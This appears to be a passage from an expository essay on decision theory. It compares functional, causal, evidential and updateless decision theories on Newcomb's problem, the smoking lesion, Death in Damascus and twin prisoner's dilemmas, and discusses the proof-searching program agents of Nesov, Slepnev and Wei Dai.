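FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares published seven years later, keeps the variable for the output and calls the relation behind its arrows subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. This would be true even of two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, built by species that never met. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, if a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, she would have written something different had the result been different. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not related in this way, because buying a green one for Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

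The theory differs from CDT in the variable it replaces and in how the agent uses what she observes. Let P be the agent's probabilities, G her graph, x her observations and V the utility of the outcome. CDT recommends

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

where E stands for the expected value. For FDT, let F_x be the variable in the agent's model for the output of FDT when it runs on P, G and x. Then

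FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(F_x = a))

An agent following CDT conditions on what she sees, whereas an agent following FDT replaces F_x if she observes x and F_y if she observes y. FDT's formula refers to itself, since the agent's model contains a variable for the output of the procedure that is using the model. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is harmless, because the agent needs a name for the output but doesn't have to know its value in advance, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to write programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

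In Newcomb's problem, setting F_x to "one box" makes the act one-boxing and gives the box a 0.99 chance of being full, so the agent takes one box. To evaluate taking both, she has to suppose that her decision function gives that output, which changes the prediction too. This answers the common objection that an agent who knows she follows FDT will be almost certain that the box is full, and should therefore take both. The dominance argument for taking both boxes holds the prediction fixed. If the agent instead holds fixed the match between her output and the prediction, changing the output from one box to two usually leaves her poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we can't use dominance to choose between the theories, because each theory constructs hypotheticals in its own way and so has its own version of dominance.

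Nozick asked one-boxers to explain how the predictor differs from a gene. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the gene does not. They support this with two offers to a causal theorist. She would agree to bind herself to take one box before the predictor made the forecast, because that would cause the box to be full. She would refuse to bind herself never to smoke, however early the offer came, because that wouldn't affect the lesion. The two problems therefore differ even by the standards of CDT. But a causal theorist can accept that a predictor can respond to a commitment made before the forecast and still deny that a choice made afterwards has the same influence.

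FDT's graph of the smoking lesion is awkward. The lesion gives people a taste for smoking, so people with and without it have different utilities and run different decision functions, and the agent must not know which one she runs. Suppose she runs the smoker's function. Setting its output doesn't affect whether she has the lesion, so the probability that she has it stays at p. Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at 1,000 dollars, so smoking is better by p × 1,000 dollars, the value of smoking times the chance that this function controls her act. She smokes, but only because in the example she doesn't know her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

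### The charge of impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT fails because it relies on hypotheticals that could not happen. Suppose a two-boxer faces an infallible predictor and gets 1,000 dollars. She says that if she had taken only one box, she would have got nothing. But that would require the infallible predictor to have made a mistake.

They support the charge with a version of Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus. Death has perfectly predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and has written down an appointment to meet her there. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. Under FDT, Death's appointment changes with her output, so she dies either way and saves the money by staying. Under CDT, she holds the appointment fixed. If q is her credence that the appointment is in Damascus, staying is worth 1,000,000(1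 − q) and fleeing is worth 1,000,000q − 1,000. The more she expects to stay, the higher q is and the better fleeing looks. The two options are equal at q = 0.5005, when each is worth 499,500.

Now a stranger offers her, for one dollar, a coin so random that even Death can't predict it. Letting it decide would give her a real chance of one half of surviving. Half the time it would send her to Aleppo, so its expected value is 500,000 − 500 = 499,500 before the price. CDT already assigns that value to both staying and fleeing, so she turns the coin down to save a dollar, even though she knows that she will certainly die without it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational", and the case is more troubling for CDT than Newcomb's problem because the coin is worth buying by the agent's own beliefs.

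The charge is weaker when the predictor makes mistakes. If she is wrong once in a hundred times, a world in which the agent takes one box and finds it empty is unlikely but possible. An agent following FDT always has to suppose that a fixed function gives an output it does not give, which is impossible however poor the predictor is. When the agents are exact copies, both theories require impossible suppositions. A causal theorist imagines one copy acting differently while the function stays the same, and a functional theorist imagines the function giving a different result.

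### Adding the decision rule to the graph

Using the same diagram for FDT and its rivals makes it easier to tell which parts of FDT produce its recommendations. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) provide such a diagram in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They are interested in AI systems, whose code others can copy or inspect. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable is paired with a mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of the agent's decision D is her decision rule R. When she faces a single decision, R is also her policy, a rule that assigns an act to everything she might observe.

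In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from R to D. Another runs from R to the mechanism of the prediction, because the predictor bases her forecast on how the agent tends to choose, and from there to the prediction itself. The decision and the prediction determine the utility U. The three theories then differ in what they do to this graph:

EDT: E(U | D = d, Obs = o)

CDT: E(U | do(D = d), Obs = o)

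FDT: E(U | do(R = r))

Conditioning on D gives the agent evidence about R and therefore about the prediction, so EDT recommends taking one box. Setting D by surgery deletes the arrow from R to D, so the decision carries no information about the prediction and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Setting R changes both the decision and the prediction.

The twins run the same source code, which compiles into a policy for each of them. Replacing the agent's policy could mean altering the compiled program in one machine, in which case the code is a common cause of both policies and the other twin is unaffected. It could also mean changing how the code compiles wherever it exists, and then an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues call the first kind of dependence physical and the second logical. The mechanised graph can represent either, but the modeller has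 to choose between them.

FDT also ignores the agent's observations when evaluating a policy, which MacDermott and colleagues call being updateless. This matters in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put a million dollars in one box if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Once an agent sees the million, EDT and CDT both compare 1,000,000 with 1,001,000, so it takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this with probability 0.99, so such agents average 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 dollars. A policy of taking only the million-dollar box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty averages 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 dollars.

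The prediction has to depend on the policy here. If it depended on the act, the graph would contain a loop, since the agent sees the result of the prediction before she acts. An agent who took one box when she saw that it was empty, and both boxes when she saw that it was full, could then make every forecast wrong.

Combining the two distinctions gives six theories.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twins |
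|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT that conditions on observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT gives the same verdicts as replacing the agent's make-up. It takes one box but defects against a twin. An agent that chooses policies doesn't need a logical variable in either version of Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's forecast physically depends on the agent's policy. Of these three problems, only the twin problem requires one. The case for the logical variable is therefore weaker than the usual presentation of FDT suggests, and its problems count for more.

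### Where the logical arrows come from

The most serious of these problems is that nobody has a general method for drawing the arrows. A randomised experiment can test a causal graph. MacDermott and colleagues describe how a researcher could assign acts to similar agents at random, so long as the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. She could also assign policies, which is all updateless CDT requires. But no experimenter can make a function give a different output everywhere at once and observe what else changes. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT has an "epistemic problem", because its users can't yet say, even in principle, how they would learn what they need to know.

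Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They are not sure that Pearl's framework can represent the dependencies satisfactorily. In their defence, they point out that CDT also takes a finished graph as its input, and that people often notice when others are predicting them and take it into account. The comparison with CDT is only partly reassuring, because a causal theorist who draws the wrong arrow can in principle discover her mistake, while a functional theorist has to rely on intuition about which parts of the world contain her computation. She uses that intuition to decide that the predictor contains it and the gene does not, so FDT's verdicts on the standard problems depend on a judgment she has already made in building the model.

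Updateless EDT may avoid the difficulty. It conditions on the policy instead of replacing it, so the agent needs only statistics about what happens to agents with different policies. It gives the same answer as FDT in every case in the table above. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute, since it seems to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. Another option is to infer the dependence by proof from a complete description of the world, without a graph.

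### Whether two processes compute the same function

Even with a method for drawing arrows, the agent would have to know which processes share her computation. A commenter on Salamon's post objected that we may never know whether two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs, which would make the question effectively meaningless. He preferred to compare two physical processes directly, just as we can see that two plants are alike without supposing that both are copies of an ideal plant.

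It is easy to tell whether a prediction depends on the agent's computation when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent or doesn't model her at all. Another commenter imagined a predictor who looks only at a dot on the agent's forehead. A red dot marks a disorder that makes people answer "one box" to every question, and a blue dot marks a working brain. An agent who replaces the output of her computation should take both boxes, since the dot doesn't depend on that output. Most real predictors fall between these two extremes. For example, statistics about people with similar backgrounds may partly reflect how those people reason, or may reflect just where they grew up.

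Yudkowsky argues that a process doesn't have to repeat every step of a computation to count as computing the same output. When the young Carl Friedrich Gauss was told to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, he is said to have seen at once that the answer was 5,050, just as slow addition would have shown. Likewise, a predictor might simulate Andy in rooms with a million different wall colours, find that he takes one box in 999 cases out of 1,000, and ignore the colour afterwards. For predictors that are only probably right, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, with a probability attached. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc and suspects that causal graphs are the wrong tool for uncertainty about mathematics.

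The prisoner's dilemma shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose the agent thinks the other player shares her computation with probability s, and otherwise cooperates with probability p whatever she does. Cooperating is worth 2s + 2(1 − s)p and defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − s)p, so she should cooperate only if s is above one half. Salamon's agent likewise cooperates only if it thinks a shared algorithm is likely enough. This is sensible when the agent is unsure whether the other player is a copy, but it doesn't help an agent who knows exactly how the other player thinks and is unsure only whether the resemblance is close enough to count as the same computation.

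### Supposing a different output

A function that outputs "cooperate" on some input does so by logical necessity, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336. To compare her options, an agent following FDT must suppose that it outputs "defect". In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so it is unclear what she should infer. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, but they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a particular predictor would have responded to a different output.

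The example from mathematics only partly supports them. Nobody has settled the twin prime conjecture, so a mathematician who supposes it false may, for all she knows, be supposing something true. But an agent who has already worked out what she will do must keep supposing something she knows is false.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider one way to avoid impossible suppositions. The agent could ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is possible, and then copy the act of whichever function did best. But the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. If she replaces that function only in her own head, the forecast stays the same and no longer matches her act when the act changes. To preserve the match, she has to suppose that everyone who predicts her actual function finds it behaving like the substitute, which is also impossible.

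## Comparing decision methods by putting a different agent in the same world

An agent who follows FDT has to suppose that a fixed function gives an output it doesn't give. Someone comparing decision theories from outside has the easier task of supposing that a different agent, with a different theory, faced Newcomb's boxes, which could have happened. To evaluate the counterfactual "a one-boxer would have done better here", she still has to replace one agent with another in her model of the world and decide what else stays the same.

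Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about anyone she examines. If the replacement arrives before the examination, a one-boxer will do far better on average than a two-boxer. If the replacement arrives after the predictor has filled the box, a two-boxer will get 1,000 dollars more than a one-boxer would, whatever the box contains. A cruder predictor who looks only at age and education will make the same forecast for any two people who match in both, so even an early replacement may not change the forecast.

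### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In Newcomb's problem, most one-boxers leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers with a thousand. One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", a question Gibbard and Harper discussed in the 1970s. As Neal presents the argument, a two-boxer has no reason to think she is an exception, so by deciding to take both boxes she seems to decide to be poor.

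These payouts show how two groups of people fared, but the argument also depends on the claim that an individual two-boxer would have been rich if she had been a one-boxer instead.

The standard reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Joyce, is that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. If taking one box is as irrational as refusing to smoke because of the lesion, the two-boxer's smaller payout shows only that the predictor pays people to be irrational. Anyone could construct a similar situation to favour a bad theory. Always choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet usually works badly, but people who followed that rule would prosper if a reliable predictor paid them and punished everyone else.

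Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we already know the alphabetical rule is bad, so we can dismiss its one success. Dismissing FDT's success in the same way would assume that taking one box is irrational, which is the point in dispute. They also call a problem unfair if it directly rewards or punishes agents for the procedure they use to decide, as the alphabetical one does. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to the act she expects, however the agent arrives at it, so an agent just has to "predictably take one box" to get the million.

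The difficulty is in the word "predictably". In a game-show story that Neal discusses, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The oracle seems to know that most such students take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The oracle is responding to a predicted act, as the definition of fairness allows, but this student could not have earned the million by choosing differently. The definition excludes the alphabetical predictor, but Newcomb's problem counts as fair under it only if the forecast would have been different for a different kind of chooser.

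### Imposing a theory on a population

Sjölander complains that authors often claim one decision theory outperforms another without defining what it means to perform well. In June 2026 he proposed a definition, using structural equations with two extra variables. D is the decision theory that an agent follows, and M is her own model of the world, which may be wrong. Together they determine the act of anyone who follows one of these three theories:

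EDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | A = a; M)

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(U(a); M)

PDT: choose the a that maximises E(U(a, ε) | ε; M)

U(a) is the utility that would result if an intervention set the act to a, and "; M" means that the agent calculates the expectation from her own model. The third theory is Sjölander's proposal, personal decision theory (PDT). As he defines them, EDT and CDT use averages over a population, while an agent following PDT estimates what each act would bring her in particular. The symbol ε stands for the error terms that distinguish her from other individuals.

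His performance measure is E(U(d)), the average utility that would result if a policymaker set everyone's decision theory to d, perhaps through education. This judges all theories by the same standard. Scoring EDT by E(U | A = a) and CDT by E(U(a)) would judge each by its own formula and compare acts instead of theories.

The earlier figures for the smoking lesion show how the measure works. If the policymaker converted everyone to EDT, nobody would smoke, but the lesion would be as common as before. The same 31% would get cancer and lose 10 each, so the average would be −3.1. If she converted everyone to CDT, everyone would also gain 1 from smoking, so the average would be −2.1.

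Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than PDT under two assumptions:

1. Each agent is right about the quantity that her theory has her maximise.
2. A theory affects utility only through the act. This would be false if, for example, following CDT made people unhappily introspective.

PDT's average utility is at least as high as any other theory's because PDT has every agent perform the act that is best for her. Under the same assumptions, CDT scores at least as high as any theory that has everyone perform the same act, including EDT. Suppose that 60% of people would get a utility of 1 from smoking and 0 from abstaining, and that the rest would get the reverse. Under CDT everyone smokes and the average is 0.6, while under PDT each person chooses the act that gives her 1, so the average is 1.

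This result depends heavily on the first assumption. An agent following PDT must know exactly how each act would turn out for her, while an agent following CDT needs only the population averages, so part of PDT's advantage comes from extra knowledge. In Lewis's version of CDT, an agent uses everything she believes about her own situation, so if she had the same knowledge as a follower of PDT, she would choose the same act. Sjölander himself suspects that some authors have always understood CDT in this personal way.

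### Whether the forecast follows the theory

In Newcomb's problem, let A = 1 mean that the agent takes both boxes and Y = 1 that the predictor has forecast this. If x is the small sum and z the large one, then

U := xA + z(1 − Y)

Sjölander lets the forecast depend on the agent's decision theory as well as on background facts about her, such as her age and education. The predictor might detect her theory from her eye movements or brain activity. The act doesn't influence the forecast, so agents following CDT or PDT take both boxes. Agents following EDT take one box if the predictor is accurate enough. Because a theory now affects the payoff through the forecast as well as the act, the second assumption fails, and PDT may no longer be the best theory.

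Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a "both boxes" forecast would rise if the policymaker imposed CDT instead of EDT. Then

E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = x − zΔ

CDT scores higher than EDT if Δ is below x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual sums. PDT scores the same as CDT if the predictor is equally likely to forecast "both boxes" for followers of either theory. If the forecast matches the choice the theory recommends 99% of the time, Δ is 0.98, and CDT averages 11,000 dollars against 990,000 for EDT. If the forecast doesn't depend on the theory, CDT averages 1,000 dollars more than EDT.

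This is the most useful result in the paper, because the predictor's record doesn't determine Δ. Suppose people's education almost completely determines which theory they follow, and the predictor looks only at their education. She could be right 99% of the time and still make the same forecasts after a policymaker changed which theory everyone follows. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument relies on her record, but the comparison between theories depends on Δ.

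A large Δ doesn't show what an agent should do in front of the boxes. A causal theorist can agree that a policymaker should teach everyone to take one box, just as she would accept an early commitment to do so, and still take both when her turn comes. The policymaker intervenes on D and the agent on A. PDT, Sjölander's own theory, also evaluates interventions on the act, so it scores $979,000 below EDT when Δ is 0.98.

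His examples also leave out interactions between agents, where replacing everyone is very different from replacing one person. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a population that always cooperates averages 2 and a population that always defects averages 1, but a single cooperator among defectors gets 0. A score for whole populations therefore doesn't show how one person should act when the others' choices don't depend on hers.

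### Predictors who sort people into categories

Neal's argument of August 2026 starts with how a predictor could work in practice. The predictor could sort people into categories by education, brain volume and so on, tell a sample from each category that they faced a real Newcomb problem, and count how many took one box. She would have to deceive this first sample about her accuracy, since she would have no data yet, but she wouldn't need new technology.

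In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. The predictor predicts one box for everyone in the second category and for a random 13.9% of the first. She is correct about 77% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. With $1,000,000 and $1,000 in the boxes, the average payoffs are as follows.

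| | Chance that the box is full | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First category | 0.139 | 139,000 | 140,000 |
| Second category | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Whole population | 0.311 | 770,000 | 231,000 |

Two-boxers do better within each category, but one-boxers are much richer overall because 73% of them come from the second category, compared with 11% of two-boxers. If we replaced a two-boxer with a one-boxer from the same category, the forecast would stay the same and the replacement would get $1,000 less. An evidential theorist can still recommend taking one box to a participant who doesn't know her category, since that choice is evidence that she is in the second. If she knew her category and the predictor's method, she would learn nothing more about the box from her choice.

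The comparison changes if we also replace the people in the survey. If a policymaker had converted everyone to one-boxing before the predictor collected her data, the predictor would have found only one-boxers and filled every box. One-boxing is therefore worse if we replace a single participant, but better if we replace the population the predictor learned from.

Neal also describes an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor fills the box for every participant if most people would take one box, and for none of them otherwise. Participants know only that the proportion of one-boxers is, for example, either 80% or 20%. Someone who initially thinks these figures equally likely and considers herself typical will be 80% confident that the box is full if she takes one box, and 80% confident that it is empty if she takes both. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, yet in any population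 the two-boxers always leave with 1,000 dollars more. One-boxers get rich only where they are the majority, and participants can't choose which population they belong to.

Neal defends taking both boxes by appealing to the common judgement that one should smoke in the lesion problem. Eells had argued that a smoker's craving is already evidence about the lesion, so her choice adds none. Neal removes the craving by imagining a lesion that influences which decision theory people use but not what they want. EDT then seems to recommend abstaining. It also seems to recommend paying for a test for the lesion even though the agent would smoke whatever the result, which Neal finds clearly irrational.

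Ahmed, replying to a similar argument about Newcomb's problem, says that learning such a result changes the agent's problem, because her act is evidence about the hidden cause only before she learns the result. His position is consistent, so Neal's argument will persuade only people who share Neal's intuition about the test. Neal's argument does show that an evidential theorist needs more than the payouts, since the payouts within each category favour taking both boxes.

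### Predictors who simulate the chooser

Neal's case for one-boxing under CDT applies to predictors with an accuracy of, say, 0.9999, who he thinks would have to simulate the chooser. Suppose the chooser thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, and wants the original to have the money in either case. If she is the original, taking one box costs 1,000 dollars. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real box. The expected causal advantage of taking one box is

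½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500

So CDT recommends one box. This depends less on the even odds than on the other assumptions, because one box is better whenever she thinks the chance that she is the simulation is greater than 1 in 1,001. If a simulation wouldn't care about the original, the chooser should consider only the case in which she is the original, and CDT recommends both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who is never sure that she isn't the original. Anyone who rejects functionalism and thinks that no simulation could be conscious will also conclude that she is the original and take both boxes.

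The agent in this argument still replaces only her act, which might affect the box because she might be the simulation. An agent who replaced the output of her computation would also take one box, so the case gives no reason to prefer replacing one variable over the other. The same is true when the predictor runs three simulations, follows the majority and lets the chooser randomise. An outside observer who could set one probability for all four copies would have each take one box with probability 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. A causal agent who doesn't know which copy she is, and expects the others to randomise as she does, arrives at the same probability.

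Neal uses both kinds of predictor to argue against FDT. A predictor who sorts people into categories doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. Its followers would then face the question "Why ain'cha rich?" To recommend one box, FDT would have to let an agent suppose that earlier participants had also chosen differently, which Neal considers extravagant. If the predictor creates a conscious simulation, CDT already recommends one box, so FDT is unnecessary.

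The remaining case is a predictor that models an agent's reasoning well without creating a conscious copy. Neal says it is hard to know whether such a predictor is possible, because consciousness is so poorly understood. If it is possible, FDT and CDT would still disagree about it. His argument also covers only human choosers. He accepts that a predictor could easily duplicate an artificial agent on a digital computer, but treats that as a separate problem.

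The simulation argument doesn't extend to the twin prisoner's dilemma either. Even if an agent can't tell which twin she is, she wants only her own payoff, so CDT still recommends defecting. Twins who compare actions by replacing the output of their shared computation do better than twins who compare them by replacing their acts. But this comparison swaps both twins at once, and a causal theorist denies that either twin's choice can do that.

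## Inferring dependence from a program that contains the agent

An outside observer can swap both twins at once because she already knows that they run the same program. An agent inside the world has to find out what else varies with its decision. FDT relies on a graph for this, and nobody has a general method for drawing the graph's arrows. In 2009 and 2010, Wei Dai, Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov developed an alternative on the blog LessWrong. Their agent starts with a program that completely describes the world and tries to deduce from it what depends on its decision.

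### Newcomb's problem without an input

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, starts from a short program that Slepnev had written for Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Let agent() be the agent's own program, which returns 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both. Let B be the content of the opaque box, which depends on the forecast, so B(1) = 1,000,000 and B(2) = 0. Let T be what the agent collects from the transparent box, so T(1) = 0 and T(2) = 1,000. Then

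world() = B(agent()) + T(agent())

The program calls agent() twice, once for the predictor's forecast and once for the agent's choice. It is a world program, meaning that it has no inputs, computes the outcome and contains the agent's own computation. Because agent() has no inputs either, the two calls are not places to insert different acts, though they look like it. Replacing both calls with the agent's code would leave no variable to set to a different act. Emmy faces this problem in *Embedded Agency*.

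In Nesov's second version, the predictor runs agent2(), a program with quite different code that always gives the same output as agent():

world2() = B(agent2()) + T(agent())

An agent that searched this program for copies of its own code would find only the one in T. It would conclude that its decision affects the thousand dollars in the transparent box but not the million.

The third version takes the act as an input, a:

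world3(a) = B(agent2()) + T(a)

Whatever agent() returns becomes a, so the situation is the same as in world2(). But the input invites the agent to vary a while holding agent2() fixed, which gives these payoffs:

| | One box: world3(1) | Two boxes: world3(2) |
|---|---|---|
| agent2() returns 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| agent2() returns 2 | 0 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 in each row, as in the dominance argument. But agent2() always matches agent(), so the payoffs of 1,001,000 and 0 never occur. An agent that reasons from this table takes both boxes and gets 1,000. Nesov calls this mistake explicit dependence bias. The agent favours a dependence written into the problem over one it would have to work out, although both affect the payoff.

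His remedy is to substitute the agent's program for the input:

world3(agent()) = B(agent2()) + T(agent())

In world2(), there is no input to vary, so the agent has to infer how the output depends on its decision. If it can prove that agent2() = agent(), it can replace one with the other and compare B(1) + T(1) = 1,000,000 with B(2) + T(2) = 1,000. Nesov calls this influence ambient control, because the agent may affect the outcome from anywhere in the program, including places where its own code does not appear.

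A causal theorist can reply that the input in world3(a) is not a bias, because it correctly marks the only thing her act affects. Nesov assumes, without refuting this reply, that the agent's task is to make the world program return as high a number as possible. An agent that takes one box does better by that standard.

### An agent that cannot recognise its own copy

A later LessWrong post, *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, models both kinds of agent as having a module that runs pieces of the world program for a limited number of steps. The ADT/UDT agent also has a module that looks for proofs that two pieces of code give the same output.

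Suppose agent2() is a copy of the agent's code under another name. An agent with only the first module can't finish running it, because the copy would run another copy, and so on without end. So the agent treats the forecast as an unknown, x, and the payoff as B(x) + T(a). Taking both boxes is then worth 1,000 more, whatever probabilities the agent gives to the values of x. The second module lets the agent replace x with a, and it then takes one box.

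The post identifies the simpler agent with CDT. This is unfair to causal theorists, who take both boxes even though they know the forecast matches the choice. A peculiar result of the model also came out in the comments. If the world program calls the same function twice, even the simpler agent treats both calls as one variable, so it takes one box and cooperates with its twin. It does neither if the programmer gave the copy a new name.

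### Slepnev's proof-searching agent

Slepnev had already described an agent that could make these inferences. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the world and the agent are both deterministic programs, and the agent has the source code of both. The agent proceeds as follows.

1. It searches through all formal proofs up to a fixed maximum length.
2. It records every theorem of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u".
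3. When the search ends, it finds the theorem with the largest u and returns the corresponding a.

In Newcomb's problem, assuming agent() = 1 gives B(1) + T(1) = 1,000,000 + 0, so the agent proves "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000". Assuming agent() = 2 gives 0 + 1,000, so it also proves "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000". The agent returns 1, and the program outputs 1,000,000. Neither proof requires the agent to examine its own code. In world2(), the agent must first prove that agent2() = agent(), and then the same two results follow.

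The proof search is useful because it can find a dependence that does not appear as a call to agent(). One reader objected that a simpler agent would do as well by replacing every call to agent() with 1 and then with 2, running the program each time and choosing the number that gives the better result. This works for world(), but in world2() it would change T and leave agent2() unchanged, which is the error in the table.

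The "if" in these theorems is the same plain logical "if" that caused trouble in Goodman's butter example. Slepnev's agent avoids the trouble by using only statements it can prove, so it needs no special theory of impossible suppositions. FDT still lacks such a theory. Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactuals with logically impossible premises "counterpossibles" and discuss two attempts to build a decision theory on them, proof search and graphical models.

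### Controlling a program whose output is fixed

Nesov argues that an agent can control a program even though the program's code already determines its output, because the agent doesn't know that output when it starts deliberating and may be unable to calculate it directly. The agent can prove some facts about the program, but it usually can't prove statements about its own decision, such as "agent() = 1". It can still make that statement true by returning 1, and then "world() = 1,000,000" is true as well.

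Nothing changes when the agent decides, since the program's output was 1,000,000 all along, as one of Slepnev's readers pointed out. Ahmed says much the same about Suzie's bet on the distant past. The agent's decision still matters in the sense that if someone had written different code for agent(), the program would be a different one and might have a different output. But only someone outside the program can make this comparison. The agent inside it has just its two theorems, one of which has a false premise.

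### Why the alternatives look consistent

If the agent returns 1, then "agent() = 2" is a false statement of arithmetic, like 2 + 2 = 5, and so implies every payoff. It implies that taking both boxes yields 1,000, and also that it yields 2,000 and a billion. A reader of Slepnev's post explained why the agent doesn't prove all of these.

1. Suppose the agent returns x and not y. It does so because the largest payoff it has proved for x is at least as high as the largest it has proved for y.
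2. Since "agent() = x" is true, the agent can prove only the actual payoff for x, provided that its axioms are consistent.
3. If it had proved two different payoffs for y, it could have derived a contradiction from "agent() = y", and from that any payoff, including one larger than the payoff for x. It would then have returned y.
4. So it proves only one payoff for each act. In Newcomb's problem these are 1,000,000 and 1,000, and it returns 1.

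The third step assumes that the additional proof fits within the limit on proof length. Designs without such safeguards can act on spurious counterfactuals, which are provable but misleading statements about an action the agent won't take.

The agent can't use this argument to work out what it will do, because the argument assumes that the agent's axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The agent therefore can't prove that the search won't find a better payoff for taking both boxes, so it can't rule out that act in advance. Each option looks to the agent like a coherent description of a possible world, though only one of them is. Nesov concludes that the problem doesn't have to specify these possible worlds or assign them utilities, because they arise from the agent's attempts to reason about the one actual program.

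This explains how the agent can compare its options better than it explains what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the search finds that act 1 implies a payoff of 5 and act 2 implies 1,000. The agent will return 2, and the payoff will be 1,000. According to another of Slepnev's readers, the claim that act 1 would have yielded 5 has no clear meaning beyond the fact that the agent found a proof of it.

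### Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

Both posts built on *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), which set out the general scheme but not how to make the inference. In Dai's theory, the agent is a program S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns a string Y. If S returns Y for X, then every program that calls S with X receives Y. Dai calls the effects on those programs "computational consequences". He uses "logical consequences" more broadly, to include effects on programs that never call S but call a subroutine that always returns the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output.

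The agent has a list of world programs it cares about and a utility for each way they might run. For every possible output Y, it forms a probability distribution P_Y over the programs' execution histories, E, and it returns the Y with the highest value of

EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

The probabilities come from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Dai left unspecified because nobody knew how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematics. The LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* defines Nesov's approach as a variant of Dai's theory that uses first-order logic in place of this subroutine.

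An agent can also use several world programs to model a predictor who makes mistakes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent could give a weight of 0.99 to a program in which the forecast matches agent() and 0.01 to one in which the forecast is the opposite. Taking one box is then worth 990,000 and taking both is worth 11,000, as in EDT.

Dai's post didn't yet use the name "updateless decision theory" (UDT), as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* notes. As in FDT, the agent never conditions on its observations. Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging, which Nesov had introduced a few months earlier. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, he pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. In Dai's program the agent starts with 100 dollars. If the predictor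 is perfect, an agent that pays ends up with 0 on heads and 10,100 on tails, an average of 5,050, while one that refuses has 100 either way. UDT therefore recommends paying, even after the coin has landed heads. Paying costs 50 dollars on average, so it is worthwhile if it raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. Agents following CDT or EDT refuse when asked, although they would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out.

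An agent that never updates can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, the agent draws balls without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, it states the probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic score rewards it for accurate probabilities. Its answer after one red ball affects only the runs that began with a red ball, and in 4/9 of those the next ball is also red. The best answer is therefore 4/9, the same as conditioning would give.

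Dai's original agent chose an output only for the input it had received. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) formally states the later version, in which the agent first chooses a whole policy and then looks up the output for its actual input. This matters when the best response to one input depends on the response to another. For example, two copies with different inputs might be paid only if their answers differ.

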